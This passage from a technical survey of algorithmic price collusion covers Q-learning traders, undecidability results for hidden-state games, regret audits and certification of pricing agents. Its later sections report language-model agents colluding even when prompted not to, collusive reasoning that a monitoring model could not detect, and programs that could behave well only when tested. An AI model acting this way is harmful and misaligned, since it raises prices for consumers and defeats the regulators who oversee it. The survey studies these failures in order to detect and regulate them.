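Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, varied the amount of noise much more. Two Q-learning agents trade in a version of the Kyle market, where they observe an asset's value and other traders place random orders. This version also includes investors who buy when the price is low and sell when it is high, without estimating the asset's value.

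Each agent's state consists of the asset's current value and the last period's value and price. If the last price moved strongly with the asset's value, somebody probably traded aggressively. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped each one only when no agent's strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods.

With little noise and many of these investors, the agents' profits were about three quarters of the way from the competitive to the cartel level. To test for a trigger, the researchers forced unexpected changes in the random orders. A change of 0.25% of an agent's usual order had no effect on average. Changes of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made the agents trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts. This pattern is much closer to a trigger price than the smooth response of the agents that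 choose output is.

Dou and colleagues found that when one agent traded more aggressively for a period, both did so in the next period and lost money. When they removed the last price from the agents' states, the extra profits disappeared, which is strong evidence that the response to prices sustains them. According to the researchers' tests, the outcome is approximately a Nash equilibrium, in the sense that neither agent can gain from a small change of strategy, but it is not fully subgame-perfect.

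When there was a thousand times as much noise, profits were still well above the competitive level, but neither agent responded when the other traded more aggressively. Dou and colleagues prove that no trigger strategy can work at that noise level, because agents can infer too little about each other's orders from the price. Trading stayed low because of the learning bias already seen in the Kyle market, where agents give up large orders after bad luck. Good luck does not offset this bias, because an agent keeps using an order that did well, and later results correct its overestimate.

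As noise increases from a low level, profits first fall because the trigger works less well, then rise again at high noise levels because the bias gets stronger. More patient agents earn more when a trigger sustains the profits, but patience hardly affects profits sustained by the bias.

When few investors ignore the asset's value, there is no trigger at any noise level. The market maker, who sets the price, then concentrates on inferring the asset's value from the total orders. The agents therefore trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, and noise again dominates the price. Tran and Yu studied a market without investors who ignore the asset's value and found that, even at low noise, the agents responded only weakly to a deviation and deviating was still profitable.

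### What an algorithm can decide when players see only part of the state

Noise also limits our ability to determine from a game's full description whether it allows collusion. The first step is to find each agent's adversarial value. An algorithm can do this if agents take turns and see the current vertex, but not always if an agent sees only which group of vertices contains the current one.

Hunter, Pauly and colleagues (2013), in *Mean-payoff Games with Partial Observation*, study games in which Eve sees only such a group and her opponent Adam tries to lower her average. They prove that no algorithm can decide for every such game whether Eve can guarantee an average of at least zero. According to *Reactive Synthesis Without Regret* (2015), the problem is undecidable both when Eve must reach the threshold and when she must exceed it, whether the average is defined by the limit inferior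 or the limit superior. It remains undecidable when Eve is limited to finite-memory strategies.

One of Hunter and colleagues' examples shows how a hidden state can require infinite memory. At each step, Eve either waits or checks. Normally, her reward is 0 for waiting and −1 for checking. But whenever she checks, Adam can secretly switch the game to a bad state, in which her reward for waiting is −1 per step. If Eve then checks again, she receives 1 per step from then on.

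Eve can guarantee an average of zero by waiting once before the first check, twice before the second, three times before the third, and so on. She never stops checking, but the checks become so rare that the average loss from them goes to zero. With finite memory, she must eventually either stop checking, which lets Adam hold her average to −1, or repeat a fixed pattern of checks with a constant average loss.

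These results concern hidden states, such as a rival's secret stock of goods, and do not make every market with secret prices undecidable. If firms A and B cannot see each other's prices, each can still guarantee itself an average reward of 1 by always pricing low, and its rival can still limit it to 1 by doing the same.

Some restricted problems are decidable. Hunter and colleagues identify classes of games in which an algorithm can find the winner, although no algorithm can always tell whether a game belongs to the largest class. *Looking at Mean-Payoff through Foggy Windows* (Hunter, Pérez and Raskin, 2015) replaces the long-run average with conditions on the average over a limited stretch of play, and shows that some of these conditions are decidable even when Eve cannot see the exact state.

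For collusion, the most relevant results are by Bouyer (2017), in *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring*. The players move simultaneously, do not randomise and see a common signal as well as their own actions. Bouyer asks whether such a game has a Nash equilibrium with payoffs within given bounds. The answer depends on who can work out the payoffs:

- If the public signal alone determines everyone's long-run average, an algorithm can decide the question.
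- If a player also needs to know its own actions to work out its average, the question is undecidable in general.

The algorithm turns the game into a contest between two players. It tracks which players might have departed from the plan and, for each suspect, what state the game could now be in if that player did. The others may not know who is responsible, so they need a response that punishes every suspect.

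Ordinary competitors usually fall into the undecidable case, because a firm's profit depends on its own secret price as well as on what everyone can see. Bouyer's results also concern only Nash equilibria, so even where the algorithm works, it does not test whether the threats are credible.

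## Testing whether given agents enforce collusion

A market that allows credible collusion can have high prices for other reasons, so an investigator has to examine the agents themselves. The conclusions the investigator can draw depend on whether the agents' strategies can be inspected or only their behaviour can be observed.

### Strategies that an investigator can read

Suppose every agent is frozen and has finite memory, and the investigator has a full description of their strategies. If we fix the strategies of all agents but one, the remaining agent faces a finite graph. Each vertex combines a position in the market with the other agents' memory states, and each arrow is labeled with the agent's reward. The agent's best long-run average reward is the highest average of any cycle it can reach. Richard Karp's 1978 algorithm finds this average in a number of steps proportional to the number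 of vertices times the number of arrows.

If the agent's own strategy earns less than this, it can gain by deviating. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain from the starting position. To check for an SPE, we repeat the calculation from every combination of market position and memory states that any sequence of moves can produce, including moves that the strategies never prescribe. For firms A and B, who take turns, the results for A are as follows, and those for B are the same:

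| Strategies | Situation | A's average if it keeps to its strategy | A's best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always price high | Any | 2 | 3 |
| Both copy the rival's price | A faces a high price | 2 | 2 |
| Both copy the rival's price | A faces a low price | 1 | 2 |
| Both play grim trigger | No low price so far | 2 | 2 |
| Both play grim trigger | After a low price | 1 | 1 |

All three pairs charge the same prices if they start high, but only the grim trigger passes in every situation.

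Checking given strategies is often much easier than deciding whether a suitable equilibrium exists. Brice and colleagues proved that the check takes polynomial time for long-run averages, and the same is true for discounted sums, despite the open question about the threshold problem for those sums. Energy games are the only exception among the five kinds of payoff they study, because checking strategies in them can be coNP-complete. Their method also works for a rule that leaves an agent some choices, by checking whether every strategy that fits the rule is in equilibrium.

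For frozen Q-learning agents with 15 prices and a one-period memory, the graph has 225 vertices and 3,375 arrows, so Karp's algorithm needs about 760,000 steps. The same computation is infeasible for language-model agents. Those in Fish and colleagues' experiment received the last 100 periods of prices, and even with 15 prices per firm there are about $10^{235}$ possible price histories of that length.

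The calculation also requires the firms' profits, which the fifth premise takes as known. If every profit in the table is within 0.05 of its true value, so is every long-run average, and the calculated gain from a deviation is off by at most 0.1. Strategies that pass the test are then an epsilon-SPE with epsilon equal to 0.1, and if a deviation's calculated gain is above 0.1, the deviation is in fact profitable.

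### What a finite record cannot settle

Outside investigators usually have only a record of past prices. If the agents care about long-run averages and may have unlimited memory, no record, however long, can rule out that they are in equilibrium.

Suppose A has undercut B for a million periods and B has never responded. Both firms might be following a plan that prescribes this behavior for exactly a million periods, followed by a grim trigger that starts with high prices. If either firm departs from the plan during the million periods, both start the grim trigger at once. Each firm's long-run average is 2 whatever happens in the first million periods, and neither can get more by deviating, so the plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. But the record also fits two firms that will price high from now on whatever happens, which is not an equilibrium. We therefore cannot tell from the record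 whether the firms are playing an equilibrium.

Forcing a price cut in the running market cannot settle whether the agents enforce collusion, because the cut and the response only add to the record of past behavior. A firm that has ignored a thousand cuts may still punish the next one forever, which is enough to deter a rival that cares only about its long-run average reward.

An investigator needs further powers to get beyond this:

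| Power | What it adds | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A known limit of $N$ joint memory states | After $3N$ periods, the record determines all later prices | Responses to prices that the agents never charge |
| Forcing deviations | The response to a chosen departure | What would have happened without it |
| Copying and resetting the agents | Two futures from the same history, and as many departures as the investigator wants to try | Anything that happens after the test ends |
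| All three | The agents' complete strategies, if they do not randomise | Nothing, given enough tests |

The figure of $3N$ periods allows $N$ for the agents to settle into a repeating cycle and $2N$ to identify it. Identifying a whole strategy takes more testing. Edward Moore's results from 1956 imply that two strategies with at most $N$ memory states each are identical if they respond in the same way to every sequence of $2N-1$ inputs. With two prices, that means trying eight sequences for strategies with two memory states, such as the grim trigger, and about 550 billion for strategies with 20. Resetting the agent between sequences matters because one low price puts a grim trigger into its punishing state permanently, so without a reset we could no longer test how it behaves before a price cut.

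Discounting makes finite tests more informative. At a discount factor of 0.95, payoffs after the first 100 periods carry only 0.6% of the total weight, so a test of that length can measure the gain from a deviation quite accurately.

### The tests in use

Researchers have proposed tests that need very different kinds of access:

| Test | What the investigator needs | What it can establish | How it errs |
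|---|---|---|---|
| Price or profit index | Prices or profits, costs and demand | Prices are above the competitive level | Does not identify the cause |
| Price correlations | Price histories | Prices move together | Firms that maximise only current profit also follow price cuts |
| Strategy graphs | Frozen policies | Where play leads from each state | The link with collusion is only statistical |
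| Regret audit | A seller's log of prices and sales, and a range for its costs | The seller responds almost optimally to its rivals' actual prices | Fails sellers that never experiment, and can pass high prices if costs are uncertain |
| Forced deviation | Control of one agent, preferably in a copy of the market | How a rival responds to that departure | Misses longer deviations that pay |
| Exact best reply | Frozen policies with little memory, and profits | Whether any deviation pays | Impractical for agents with long memories |
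| Reading the agents' reasoning | What the agents write | The reasons they give | The reasons may not match their behaviour |

Collusion indices can be high even when no agent is responding to a rival. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the seller with the lowest price gets every customer. Two UCB sellers kept prices 93% of the way from cost to the price ceiling, although each learned only from its own profits.

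A collusion index, where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel, can also change when behaviour does not. This happened with the language models that ignored the volume of random trading in the Kyle market. Under the formula Tran and Yu derive, two traders who always order one unit per unit of value score −1.7 at the standard volume of random trading, 1.2 at twice that volume and 2.6 at four times that volume.

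Eschenbaum and Meylahn don't need costs, demand or price histories. They use only the graph of a pair's frozen policies, where each arrow leads from one state to the next. Two features of the graph are strongly correlated with the usual profit index: how many arrows lead into the states where play ends up, and how often a single state lies on the shortest paths between others. This would be useful to an investigator who cannot rely on the fifth premise. But because threats can't be identified from the profit index, the correlation doesn't show that they can be identified from the graph.

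### The regret audit

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose that each seller should prove from its own data that it is not colluding. They define a seller as not colluding if it approximately best-responds to the market it faces, including its rivals' actual prices. A seller can meet this condition whatever the others do.

The measure they use is *calibrated regret*, also called swap regret. It is the extra profit per round that the seller could have earned by replacing each price it used with another, for example by charging 9 whenever it charged 10. Let $\pi^t$ be the distribution from which the seller draws its price in round $t$, let $x^t(p)$ be what it would sell at price $p$ given its rivals' actual prices, and let $c$ be its unit cost. If $\sigma$ is a rule that replaces each price with another, calibrated regret after $T$ rounds is

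$$R^T(c)=\max_{\sigma}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi^t}\Big[(\sigma(p)-c)\,x^t(\sigma(p))-(p-c)\,x^t(p)\Big].$$

A seller is non-collusive if its calibrated regret tends to zero. A regulator may not know the seller's cost, so a seller is *plausibly* non-collusive if this holds for some cost within a reasonable range.

When firms A and B set prices simultaneously, two firms that always price low have no regret. Two firms that always price high each have a regret of 1, as do two that play grim trigger, because a low price would have earned 3 instead of 2 against the same rival prices. The audit flags both high-priced pairs but cannot distinguish them, because it holds the rival's prices fixed. An investigator could also calculate each firm's exact best reply to its rival's strategy. If a price cut would raise a firm's profit against the rival's past prices but not against the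 rival's strategy, the rival's response deters the cut.

Sellers can collude and still pass a weaker test, which requires only that no single price would have earned them more. In an example by Hartline and colleagues, the competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. One seller always charges 0.66, while the other charges 0.30 to buyers it recognises as unwilling to pay much and 0.66 to everyone else. No single price would have earned the second seller more, but it would have earned more by keeping the 0.30 price and lowering the 0.66 price to 0.60. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that sellers can also pass the weaker test at high prices without such private information about buyers.

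The main difficulty is that the data contain sales only at the prices the seller actually charged. The refined audit handles this in four steps:

1. Estimate what the seller would have sold at each price. If it charged $p$ in a round, divide its sales by the probability $\pi^t(p)$ of choosing that price. For the other prices it might have chosen, enter zero. These estimates are correct on average. For a price it would never have chosen, use the estimate for the next lower price that it might have chosen, since sales cannot rise with the price. If there is no such price, assume that it would have sold the maximum amount.
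2. For each price, find the replacement with the largest estimated gain, and add up these gains. The total estimates the *pessimistic regret*, the highest regret that is compatible with the data.
3. Find the cost in the allowed range that makes this total smallest.
4. Add a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the result is at most $2r$, where $r$ is the regret that the regulator tolerates.

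The guarantee needs enough data. Suppose there are $k$ possible prices, the highest is $\bar p$, and the seller chooses each price it uses with probability at least $\underline\pi$. If

$$T\ \ge\ 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline\pi}+1\right)^2,$$

then a seller whose pessimistic regret at its true cost is at most $r$ passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A seller whose pessimistic regret is at least $2r$ at every allowed cost fails with probability at least $1-\alpha$. There is no guarantee for sellers in between.

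These guarantees are strong, but they require a huge amount of data. With ten prices up to 1, a tolerated regret of 0.05, a minimum probability of 5% and 95% confidence, the audit needs about 290 million rounds. A seller that drew a new price every second would need nine years to complete them. But this is a worst-case bound, and Hartline and colleagues obtained informative estimates from a million simulated rounds.

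A seller charging high prices can pass the test if the regulator is uncertain about its costs. In those simulations, two Q-learning sellers mostly settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but about 0.003 if its cost was assumed to be 0.3. With a regret limit of 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its cost, but pass if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible.

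The audit can also fail honest sellers. A seller that always charges the competitive price has no data on higher prices, so the audit assumes it could have sold just as much at those prices and assigns it a high regret. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because the seller is responsible for collecting the evidence, and a little experimentation would provide it. Sellers that simply optimise badly also fail. In the market that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe, the learner can pass, but the fixed seller fails because it would have earned more against the learner's actual prices by always charging slightly less.

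A pass applies only to the observed data, not to the algorithm in general. For example, a seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive program passes if it happens to run the competitive one. Hartline and colleagues show that no audit of observable data alone could do better, because the data contain no information about the program that did not run.

*Colosseum* (2026) uses regret outside markets, to measure how much a group within a team of language-model agents harms the others by pursuing its own objective instead of the team's common one. Because the common objective is explicit, an auditor can calculate, without rerunning the agents, what would have happened if the group had acted differently. The method excludes long sequences of decisions by design, so it does not test threats of future punishment.

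### Reading what agents write

Language models often write out their reasoning before they choose a price, which might make an audit unnecessary if that reasoning can be trusted. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested how far it can be trusted, using nine models in markets with two and three firms. For two firms, they extracted the causal claims each agent made, such as that its rival's price affected its own, and compared them with statistical tests of which quantities helped to predict which. They also compared agents' stated intentions with their pricing.

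Accurate reasoning did not guarantee competitive prices. In markets with three firms, GPT-5's references to its rivals matched the statistical links between prices perfectly. It still charged more than the competitive price in both two-firm and three-firm markets. The most collusive model described the causes of its prices inaccurately but openly stated an intention to cooperate.

A monitor looking for cooperative intentions might therefore have caught the most collusive model, so the evidence does not show that reading the reasoning is useless. The perfect match for GPT-5 is also a weak result, because a link counted even if an agent mentioned a rival in only a handful of the 300 rounds. Lee and Park did not force any agent to deviate, so they could not check whether agents that wrote about retaliation would retaliate.

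*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. In its experiments, the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 agents was steered towards either very collusive or very competitive prices, and another language model could not detect the difference from what the agents wrote. Some agents colluded even when prompted not to, so a firm's instructions are not reliable evidence either.

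### What an authority has to prove

Because US courts now look for an agreement, even conclusive proof that two agents punish price cuts would not be enough to win a case. Hartline and colleagues recount that earlier rulings, in 1939 and 1946, found illegal collusion without an explicit agreement. An authority without direct evidence of an agreement now has to show parallel conduct and further evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. A forced-deviation test cannot supply that further evidence, because it shows only that one firm responds to another's prices.

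A law that made passing a regret audit compulsory could remove the need to prove an agreement. This would be a *per se* rule, which prohibits a practice without examining its effects in the particular case. San Francisco's ban on using algorithms to set rents is another *per se* rule. A court would still need the *rule of reason*, under which it examines the circumstances of the market, to decide which costs are plausible.

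Firms could also obey a court order under such a law, because some algorithms achieve vanishing calibrated regret whatever their rivals do. However, the law would prohibit some independent and rational decisions. For example, a firm would violate it by keeping its price high only because it expects its rival to match any cut.

Laws that California and New York passed in 2025 take a different approach. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) describe these laws as attempts to suppress implicit communication between algorithms, and argue that a ban on all such communication would also prohibit good competitive algorithms. An algorithm with vanishing calibrated regret uses any useful pattern in past play, and they prove that in some games, learning by such algorithms inevitably creates useful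 patterns. They constructed these games for the proof, so it does not show how often the problem would arise in ordinary markets. The result is a good argument against requiring complete independence, but not against banning the exchange of confidential data.

### Certifying agents before they set prices

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes shifting the burden of proof to firms. The law would presume that a firm using a reasoning agent for market decisions intends to collude unless the agent had passed a test of its behaviour in representative situations. No complete test of this kind exists yet, though preliminary experiments suggest that training can lead agents to set more competitive prices.

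One objection is that collusion in simple simulations may not carry over to real markets. The paper's reply is that real markets would make collusion easier because they have stable competitors and predictable demand. This is doubtful, since they also have more sellers and more varied software, both of which lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiments.

Another objection is that certification would hold software to a stricter standard than human managers, who may lawfully follow each other's prices. The paper's reply to this is more convincing. The law tolerates tacit collusion among people partly because it is hard to sustain and prove, not because it is harmless, so the case for tolerating it is weaker if software makes it easy.

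Critics may also prefer to rely on existing law, competition between AI suppliers, or monitoring of deployed agents. The paper argues that courts would lack evidence of intent, firms would prefer the agents that earn the most, and monitoring cannot help if violations leave no trace. The last point is too strong, because a regret audit uses the data that a deployed agent produces.

The best argument for certification is that an examiner in a laboratory has advantages an outside observer lacks. The examiner knows the costs and demand, can copy and reset the agents, and can force as many deviations as necessary. These advantages restore the fifth premise, but only for the test market. Hartline, Long and Zhang warn that no test can cover more than a small part of the situations a pricing program may face, and that a program could behave well only when tested, as Volkswagen's engine software did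 in emissions tests.

Bichler and colleagues found that prices also depend on how a firm connects the model to its market, so a certificate would have to cover the whole system that the firm installs, not just the model. The firm would need a new certificate after changing the model, the prompt or the data that the agent receives.
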